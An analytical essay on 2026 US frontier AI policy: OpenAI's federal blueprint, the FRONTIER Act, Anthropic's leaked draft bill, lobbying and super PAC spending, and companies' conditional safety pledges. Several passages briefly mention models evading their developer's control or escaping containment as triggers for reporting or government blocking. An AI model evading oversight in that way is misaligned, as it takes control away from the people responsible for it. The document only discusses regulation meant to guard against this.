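By June 2026, OpenAI wanted binding federal rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and then build on them. Lehane's "reverse federalism", the campaign for matching state laws, was meant to lead to such a standard.

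The blueprint goes further than any of the three state laws. Besides requiring safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits, it would make developers protect unreleased model weights from theft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before public release, and developers would have to publish the findings and say how they had responded. OpenAI also opposed giving developers blanket protection from liability.

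But the centre could only recommend changes. It could not block a release, so a careless company could publish an explanation and release its model immediately while a careful one was still fixing the same problem.

OpenAI added a deadline for the centre's evaluations. If the centre missed it because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect developers from the long queues that Sacks predicted. It would also let a future Congress weaken the evaluations by cutting the centre's budget, without repealing them. The evaluations would become compulsory only once the centre had enough expertise, and OpenAI suggested no date for this.

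Pielemeier and colleagues found that by November, OpenAI no longer had a clear position on blocking releases. The company may have reconsidered after the summer's incidents, but it hasn't clearly said so.

Once the national framework was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks, but states could still regulate other matters, such as children's use of AI. Reverse federalism would therefore end in a national ceiling, meaning states could not set stricter rules on those risks. If Congress had made SB 53 the ceiling in late 2025, Illinois could not have added audits in 2026, and OpenAI would have had no state audit law to recommend to Congress.

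Lehane told Politico that the state laws would in effect "create the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". This fairly describes 2023, when Altman asked for licences, but leaves out March 2025, when OpenAI asked for a voluntary scheme. The company asked for binding federal rules again only after the states had made some regulation unavoidable. Its 2026 requests are real requests for regulation, but they don't show that it had earlier opposed state bills because it wanted strong federal law.

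### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan gave companies a specific federal bill to support or oppose. Their first version was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June 2026. In July they introduced its frontier safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), this official would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and license the organisations that check developers. California's SB 53 sets no such minimum. Bullock cites xAI as an example of the result, since it complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. A federal minimum could force xAI to do as much as its competitors, which is the aim of a level-playing-field appeal.

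According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, developers would face two kinds of check. An auditor would certify that each large developer follows its own framework, as in Illinois. For the very largest developers, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the first check but not the second.

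The duties depend on revenue. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, puts the lower threshold at $50 million and the threshold for very large developers at $5 billion. Roll Call reported that the June draft applied its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the final bill reaches much smaller firms. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations. The bill text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts the computing used in a model's original training and in later changes to it. A company with $60 million in revenue might therefore have duties because it substantially modified someone else's frontier model, which is close to the problem Sacks raised about custom models.

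Under the bill, developers would have to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require. PolicyRisk adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California's SB 53, harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

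In return, Congress would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock had criticized the June draft's three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development because it was unclear which laws that covered. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful overall. He said a very reasonable compromise would be a "one-to-one" trade, in which Congress replaced state rules on audits, disclosure and incidents with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

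The FRONTIER Act is closer to that trade. According to the Revolving Door Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the bill within a day, partly because it dealt only with catastrophic risks.

OpenAI is the only large developer known to have taken a public position on the bill. In July, Lehane called the June draft "a productive step forward" and said that many of its provisions deserved support. In September he told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside audits. The June blueprint had already asked for such a mandate, but supporting a provision in a bill is a stronger commitment.

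A company that supports parts of a bill can still oppose the rest. The power to suspend a model is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's blueprint, which left decisions about release to developers. OpenAI could show that it wants a strong federal law by endorsing that power too, or by proposing another way to stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have publicly endorsed or opposed the FRONTIER Act. Google's and Meta's silence is unsurprising, since neither wants the government to have a general power over releases. Anthropic's is more surprising, because the bill contained much of what it had asked for in June. Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft.

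### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Anthropic had just published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed compulsory testing by independent evaluators. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated on Capitol Hill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

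Many safety advocates were appalled. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's public requests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them | Need a federal licence | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
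| Risk that justifies blocking | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | The same numbers | Any unacceptable risk in four areas |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The government, with safeguards against favouritism |
| State frontier laws | Overridden; states also couldn't suspend models over catastrophic risks | Overridden | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
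| Stricter standards later | Only through a new act of Congress | The Under Secretary can write rules | Requirements that grow as AI advances |

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim praised its rules on companies' security and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research. Its computing threshold, which Sacks attacked, was also lower, at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

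An evaluator would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. According to Bot Mutiny, a developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a good result, but the developer could still switch evaluators the following year.

Suppose one firm spends three months on an evaluation and usually finds problems, while another spends two weeks and rarely does. If both meet the legal requirement, a developer in a hurry will hire the second firm, and the first will have to become faster and more lenient or lose its customers. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made the same criticism of the Illinois law in July, and blamed the state's limited capacity to run a licensing system, a limitation that Congress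 does not share.

This was a surprising gap in a bill from Anthropic, which has often warned that competition makes AI developers less careful. Competition can also make the firms that evaluate those developers less careful. Anthropic evidently knew this, since it had publicly proposed assigning evaluators at random so that developers could not pick the most lenient one.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above a set threshold, and only if that harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Anthropic took the threshold's numbers from California's law, where they mainly determine which risks a developer must write about and report. In the draft they would determine when the government could act, which is a far more consequential use. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers for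 its emergency power, so this criticism applies equally to it.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. A model that helps an amateur learn to make a pathogen could be extremely dangerous for a year before anyone uses it that way, and a court might well decide that the risk was serious but not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, although it defines an imminent risk as "present or impending" and leaves the first decision to the Commerce Department.

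Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its own case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical judgement, but here a judge who had never worked on AI would have to assess the evidence independently.

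The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed the factors that mattered.

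In June, Amodei had compared his proposal to the regulation of aircraft. A manufacturer has to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration before it can sell a new type of airliner, and the agency doesn't need a court's permission to ground one. The leaked draft reversed this by letting a developer release its model unless the government could prove it was dangerous.

Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These provisions resemble the FRONTIER Act. But Hashim reports that the bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder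 to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

The Commerce Department would never have had the power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Because state laws would also have been overridden, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Anthropic had itself said when it endorsed SB 53 that regulators should be able to update the rules.

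### Cimino's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, so Anthropic had drafted one for a few of them. The draft did not include everything the company wanted, such as the ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing, which were too new to include.

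He conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had believed since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that even then preemption should be "scalpel-like". Anthropic would rewrite the clause to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits the states. That is a reason to offer some preemption, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic offered so much in return for such a weak federal standard.

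Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has followed these bills closely, replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible disasters, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later.

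Mowshowitz also observed that workplace safety law already works almost like that. The government must go to court, but a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. If Anthropic's bill allowed the same, the delay would shrink to hours or days, and much of the dispute would be resolved.

Whether it is better to suspend a model immediately or wait for a court depends on how often the government is right. Suppose officials suspect that a model can help design a dangerous virus, and a court needs two weeks to decide. Suspending the model for those two weeks would cost the developer and its customers $200 million. If leaving it in use creates a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss is $500 million, so it is better to suspend the model first. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $50 million, so it is better to wait. The more false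 or politically motivated alarms a company expects, the more it will want a court to decide first.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5. Bullock wrote that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He thought the order might have been justified but criticized the government for using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process.

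It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented a repeat. Stanciuc reports that it let no other agency or official suspend a model, but Cimino said it would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the government could still have avoided the court by using export controls again, and the high bar would mainly have constrained officials who followed the new procedure.

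Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, who thought that Anthropic was willing to correct details but that it did not understand why advocates objected to its circulating such a bill at all. In his view, they objected because legislators would learn from a draft by the company best known for safety how little they could ask for.

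### Amodei's reply to Bullock

On 7 December, Amodei replied to Bullock in a post on X, where he also defended his work on SB 1047. According to 凤凰网's translation, he understood Bullock to be arguing that Anthropic's lobbying did not match its public positions, and he strongly disagreed.

Amodei said he had told his team to go ahead with the draft to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework. He also thought that, for the first time, federal legislation might do more good than harm. But he had not read the text. He wrote that the draft was only a quick attempt to write something down, and that he would have worked on it as closely as he had on SB 1047 if it had been a serious push to pass a law.

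Anthropic's CEO took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text to look like a complete bill and making the preemption language too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he also said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

He then committed Anthropic to supporting five measures from his November essay on pacing:

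- internal risk assessments
- compulsory tests and audits
- evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- waiting periods before a company uses a new model to develop the next
- limits on pace that include blocking a model on safety grounds

He added that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. Anthropic would support state and federal bills or propose amendments, depending on how well the bills matched these ideas.

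This is a much better offer than the leaked draft. It is also a change from June 2025, when Amodei was willing to let a federal disclosure law override state laws. But the word "mainly" allows for exceptions. Cimino had said in October that common federal standards made sense for disclosure and incident reports, so Anthropic may still want a ceiling on those subjects.

Amodei continued to defend court review of agencies' decisions to block models. He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block models might become lax, because nothing forces them to follow a rigorous process. He thought an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge would often be stricter in practice, even if the rule sounds weaker.

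Amodei's argument has some merit. The Federal Aviation Administration has great power over aircraft, yet it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. But the Food and Drug Administration also decides whether companies may sell their products, and its critics more often complain that it is too slow and demanding. The argument is a good reason to make officials explain their decisions, which a court could review soon after a suspension. It does not justify the draft's provisions that the court ignore the officials' expertise and that the model stay on sale in the meantime.

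Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing backed by a real power to block a release, and that nobody had pressed it to do so. He may be right about 2026, but Altman and Microsoft both proposed licences in 2023, and a regulator that can refuse a licence can block a release. Anthropic's position is therefore not the first of its kind, though OpenAI's later retreat makes it more unusual.

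### What the draft says about Anthropic's consistency

Anthropic was inconsistent on preemption. It publicly asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed something rigorous, but the text it privately gave congressional offices would have overridden those laws in exchange for evaluators without licences and a blocking power that the government would have struggled to use. Amodei insisted that Anthropic advocated the same things in private as in public, which is hard to reconcile with his admission that the preemption clause was too broad.

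The rest of the draft was more consistent with what Anthropic had asked for in June than the harshest critics acknowledged. It required outside evaluation of frontier models and created a way to block them. But the draft weakened the blocking power almost to the point where it would rarely have any effect.

Haste plausibly explains the preemption clause, which Anthropic disowned within days. It doesn't explain the procedure for blocking a model, because Amodei still defends the idea behind it after months of criticism. Haste is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first response, which was to recommend the policies to Congress. If the text was not even meant to open a negotiation, as Amodei later wrote, Anthropic could have said so on the day of the leak.

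Anthropic's motive is unclear, because business interests and a sincere wish for strong rules would lead to much the same clause. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern about safety, and cites Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would want to assure investors that officials cannot easily withdraw its main product. But a company that sincerely wanted strong rules might also want a court to restrain an administration that had just forced one of its models off the market.

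The evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals is mixed. The low computing threshold would have brought more competitors under the law, but compliance would have been cheap because developers could choose and pay unlicensed evaluators. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would more likely have asked for an expensive licensed audit.

Any comparison with other companies should also take into account that Anthropic's draft was leaked. OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobby Congress, and their private proposals may be weaker or stronger than their public statements. Nobody outside the negotiations can compare those proposals with Anthropic's draft unless the companies publish them or someone leaks them.

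The FRONTIER Act is an early test of Amodei's promise. It would require audits and create a power to suspend models, but it would also override state frontier laws, while Amodei prefers a federal floor that states can exceed. By the standard he set in December, Anthropic should support the bill's audits, licensing rules and suspension power and ask Congress to let states require more. If Anthropic instead uses the preemption dispute as a reason to stay silent about the whole bill, it will be doing what OpenAI did in 2024, when it cited a preference for federal law and supported federal bills that required no safety tests.

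## Lobbying and election spending

Companies' private proposals to Congress seldom leak, but US law requires companies to report what they spend on federal lobbying and super PACs to report their donors and spending. Outsiders can use these records to partly check whether a company that asks for binding rules also funds efforts to pass them.

### Federal lobbying

OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, six months after Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing for AI, and Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. Meta, Google and Microsoft were already spending roughly $19 million, $14 million and $10 million a year by 2023. OpenAI spent about $0.3 million that year, judging by the Revolving Door Project's three-year total.

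The table shows spending since then in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures through March 2026 come from its own filings, which the website LegiList compiles. Most of the others come from two publications by the reform group Issue One, *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, reprints Issue One's figures for the first quarter of 2026. The approximate figures for 2024 follow from the yearly changes Issue One reports.

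| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google (Alphabet) | about 15 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | about 10 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta spent another $5.9 million from July to September, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). For the same months, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) gives only a combined figure of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, up 23 percent from the previous quarter.

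Different compilers' totals don't always match. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet's 2025 spending at $13.1 million, $3.5 million less than Issue One does. The compilers may treat subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms differently. These discrepancies don't change the broad pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their lobbying quickly, but Meta spent more in the first half of 2026 (about $13 million) than those two combined from the start of 2025 to June 2026 (about $12 million).

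### What a lobbying report leaves out

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven lobbyists, the parts of the government they contacted and more than a dozen bills, including the Chip Security Act, the annual defence bill and a bill on children's online safety. The form doesn't require filers to state a position, so the report doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted any of the bills to pass. A company trying to strengthen a bill can file the same entry as one trying to defeat it.

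Companies also report a single sum for the whole quarter, so the form doesn't show whether Anthropic spent most of the $2 million on safety rules or very little of it. Its entries include AI legislation and standards, but also export controls, energy, health care and "supply chain risk", the label at the centre of its dispute with the Pentagon. During that quarter, Anthropic publicly asked Congress not to override state laws without a rigorous federal one. Only general entries, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", seem to cover this.

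The totals for older companies are even harder to interpret because those companies lobby on many other subjects. Issue One, for example, accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity for the industry to a children's safety bill. Even so, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once during the year rose from 11 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2025.

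Federal lobbying reports omit state lobbying, although states passed the only American laws on frontier models. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI hired three more people to work on state policy, and says the company successfully influenced the California and New York laws. OpenAI's federal total therefore excludes its lobbying on those laws.

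### Leading the Future

Election spending is easier to interpret than lobbying because a super PAC has to report which candidates it supports or opposes. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave about $25 million that year, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave about the same.

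*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the network's stated mission is to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the people who support them, and that it argues for a national approach to AI standards. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes the network's aim as electing members of Congress who favour lighter regulation. These descriptions are compatible, because a national standard can be light. OpenAI also asks for "national standards", and someone who uses the phrase could want compulsory audits or could want to get rid of state laws.

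Sledge traces the strategy of the Leading the Future network to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum and spent it opposing candidates who wanted stricter regulation and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future likewise has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. A third affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

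Most voters who see the network's advertisements would not guess that AI companies were involved. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither message concerns AI. A group trying to persuade the public to accept lighter regulation would presumably have mentioned AI, so the advertisements look more like favours to future legislators.

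Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings show less, with the tracker Citation Needed counting $75.8 million raised and $24.7 million spent by the three main super PACs as of July. The $140 million figure may include pledges or money held by the nonprofit.

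By 26 October, the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge found that it had spent mostly in safe seats, and campaign finance experts told him the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Spending in a safe seat rarely changes who wins, but the winner may remember the support. The unspent money can also influence legislators, since they know it will be available for the next election.

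Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which makes it harder to see who ended up with the money. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Meta's committees and Anthropic's $40 million

Meta funds its own super PACs with company money, so they clearly act for the company. They concentrate on state elections and support candidates who are friendly to the AI industry. In 2025 Meta set up the American Technology Excellence Project, which works across the country, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. By February 2026 it had committed about $65 million to them, more than twice what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

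Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stricter AI regulation, and another $20 million in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson heads the group. Its allied super PACs, Jobs and Democracy (which supports Democrats) and Defending Our Values (which supports Republicans), were created to counter Leading the Future. Sledge reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to this network.

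Sledge writes that Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the company's money on elections. That condition restricts less than it seems to, because the gift can free up other donors' money for elections. For example, a nonprofit that has $5 million from other donors and needs $3 million for salaries and research has $2 million left for elections. If Anthropic's gift pays for the salaries and research, the nonprofit can spend all $5 million on elections.

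Political advertisements can promote a policy and help a politician at the same time. Public First Action, for example, spent about $100,000 on an advertisement praising Representative Nikki Budzinski, who had called for government oversight of AI. Critics have complained that Public First reveals little about its donors, although the network supports transparency.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

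Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 in a heavily Democratic district in New York City. Leading the Future opposed him in the Democratic primary, and Public First's network supported him. Politico initially reported well over $1 million in spending against Bores. According to Sledge, the two networks ultimately spent $21.3 million for and against him, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

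How much each side spent is less clear. According to Earle, groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC backing him. That would leave about $11 million spent against him. But Citation Needed's July tally, which may have been incomplete, shows Leading the Future's super PACs spending only $8 million against all Democrats. By that count, Bores's supporters would have outspent his opponents.

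Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The result doesn't show that the advertisements decided the race or that voters disliked the RAISE Act, since they had many other reasons to prefer one Democrat over another. His defeat may still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, because a sponsor who later runs for Congress could face several million dollars in hostile advertising.

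Leading the Future says it wants national standards, but that preference poorly explains its campaign against Bores. In Congress, he could no longer have written state laws and could have helped write a federal one, so someone who objected only to a patchwork of state laws would have had little reason to keep him out. The network's donors probably feared that he would want a strict national law, which is a legitimate reason to oppose a candidate.

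OpenAI published its proposal to build a national standard from the California, New York and Illinois laws in the month Bores lost. The timing was awkward because its president was helping to pay for a campaign against Bores, who had sponsored the New York law. OpenAI could reply, probably truthfully, that it liked the amended RAISE Act but not the stricter bill Bores had originally passed.

### Whether Brockman's money counts as OpenAI's

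OpenAI responds that Brockman donates in a personal capacity and that the company doesn't fund Leading the Future. Executives do have their own political views. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and they could have had reasons unrelated to AI.

Critics generally don't accept the distinction. Campaign Legal Center groups AI developers, their executives and their investors together as "Big AI" and argues that they are buying the policies they want. It counts over $180 million in donations and names OpenAI itself, as well as Brockman and Altman, among the donors. This is consistent with OpenAI's answer, because the total covers many groups besides Leading the Future.

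Campaign Legal Center's total suits its purpose of showing how much money a few rich donors put into elections, but it is a misleading guide to what AI companies want. It combines spending by Anthropic and by the investors behind Leading the Future, who paid for opposite sides of the Bores race. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, also overlooked this split when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

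But Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president, and he and Altman signed its November memo on keeping people in control of AI. Much of his fortune depends on the company's value. Legislators who watched the Bores race would reasonably wonder whether they might face a similar campaign if they opposed OpenAI, even if nobody at OpenAI had approved the campaign in that race. To dispel that impression, OpenAI would have to say that it disagrees with the campaign, not only that it didn't pay for it.

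His donations are therefore good evidence of what one of OpenAI's two most prominent leaders wants, but weaker evidence of the company's position. Andreessen Horowitz's donations are even weaker evidence of OpenAI's position. The firm has invested in OpenAI, but it also invests in many startups that would suffer more than OpenAI from rules on small developers or open models, so it would have reason to fund Leading the Future even if it owned no part of OpenAI.

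The same standard should apply to Amodei's $1 million. The gift was personal, but Anthropic gave forty times as much to an allied group, so his giving does not conflict with the company's.

### Trade associations

Lobbying by trade associations raises a similar problem, except that the member companies themselves pay for it. Google and Meta, for example, belonged to an association that opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it.

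Membership in the association is weak evidence of what either company wanted, because a member may dislike one position and stay for the association's work on other subjects, such as trade or copyright. But Meta praised SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. If it had made the same statement while the association was asking for changes, legislators could have given the association's objection less weight.

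In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the technology lobby's campaign against SB 315, so legislators knew that the lobby did not speak for two of the companies the bill's audits would affect most.

Issue One reports that the trade group TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, and that NetChoice, another trade group, spent $60,000. Disclosures like these don't show which members asked for the lobbying or which objected. A company could make its own position clear by listing the bills on which it disagrees with its associations.

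### What each company's spending supports

Meta publicly opposes government review before release, and its spending matches that position. It spends the most on lobbying and funds candidates who are friendly to the industry. Meta doesn't fit the theory that companies praise strict rules while secretly fighting them, because it never asked for strict rules.

Google's and Microsoft's lobbying totals show almost nothing about whether their calls for AI regulation are sincere, because both companies lobby on many other subjects and the disclosure forms don't show which positions they took. Microsoft's 2023 proposal for AI licences had no visible effect on its lobbying spending, which was about $10 million in both 2024 and 2025. This is only slight evidence that licensing was a low priority, since a company can lobby for a new idea without spending more.

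OpenAI's own lobbying fits any of the three explanations for companies' behaviour. Brockman's donations best fit the view that support for regulation weakens when strict rules might pass, but they are only partial evidence against OpenAI. The company endorsed audits in Illinois while Brockman, its president, was funding a network that opposes stricter rules. OpenAI's leaders may disagree with each other, or the company may benefit from having allies on both sides.

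Of the five companies, only Anthropic is known to have given large sums of company money to a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. It gave $40 million, about 13 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025. A company that sincerely wanted common rules would do this, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic supports regulation only in general.

Anthropic's political spending also fits its commercial interests. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic's lobbying reports include export controls and distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Export controls and limits on distillation would each help protect Anthropic from Chinese rivals, although Amodei also defends export controls on safety grounds. For a company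 worth close to $1 trillion, $40 million is a small expense if the spending improves its reputation with customers and recruits.

Public First Action's future spending could help distinguish these motives. If the group campaigns for licensed evaluators and a stronger power to block models, Anthropic will have helped fund a campaign for stricter rules than those in its own leaked bill. Those rules would also bind Anthropic, so a company interested only in burdening its rivals would have little reason to keep funding the campaign.

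## What companies did without a binding rule

AI companies have taken some expensive precautions that no law required. These precautions are evidence of the companies' motives and help test their main premise, that careful firms lose business to careless ones.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written the fear of undercutting into their own safety policies. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework. OpenAI explained that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it promised to:

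- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently meaning more protective than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", and that safety experts were split over the changes.

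The conditions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Suppose its safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70 percent and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer could then compare itself with OpenAI and settle for 75 percent. The condition about overall risk should prevent large cuts, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it.

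When OpenAI published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, it said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Laws such as SB 53 require a developer to follow its published framework, but if the framework includes an exception for when rivals are careless, a developer that uses the exception is still following the framework.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under it, the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, released in February 2026, made a pause depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead.

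For example, if Anthropic is two months ahead and needs three months to fix a dangerous model, the policy requires it to wait two months, after which it can continue with the problem unsolved. If it is level with its rivals, this clause doesn't require it to wait at all. The Atlas Daily headline *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* is therefore a little too harsh, since the policy does require some delay, but only for as long as Anthropic can wait without falling behind.

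Critics complained that the earlier policy had read like an unconditional promise. They argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the revision, replied that voluntary policies could be useful without being "ironclad", and argued that legislators find it easier to require a precaution that many developers have already adopted. Besides what Anthropic promises to do alone, the new policy describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risks low.

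In a June 2026 report on AI systems that help build their successors, Anthropic called for the world to keep open the option of slowing down, but repeated that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

These clauses support the undercutting argument, because a company that expected to lose nothing by being careful would have no reason to write them. They also give companies an excuse to be less careful. OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. If two companies would each pause only if the other did, neither might ever pause. A law that made both pause would remove both the reason for the clauses and the excuse they provide.

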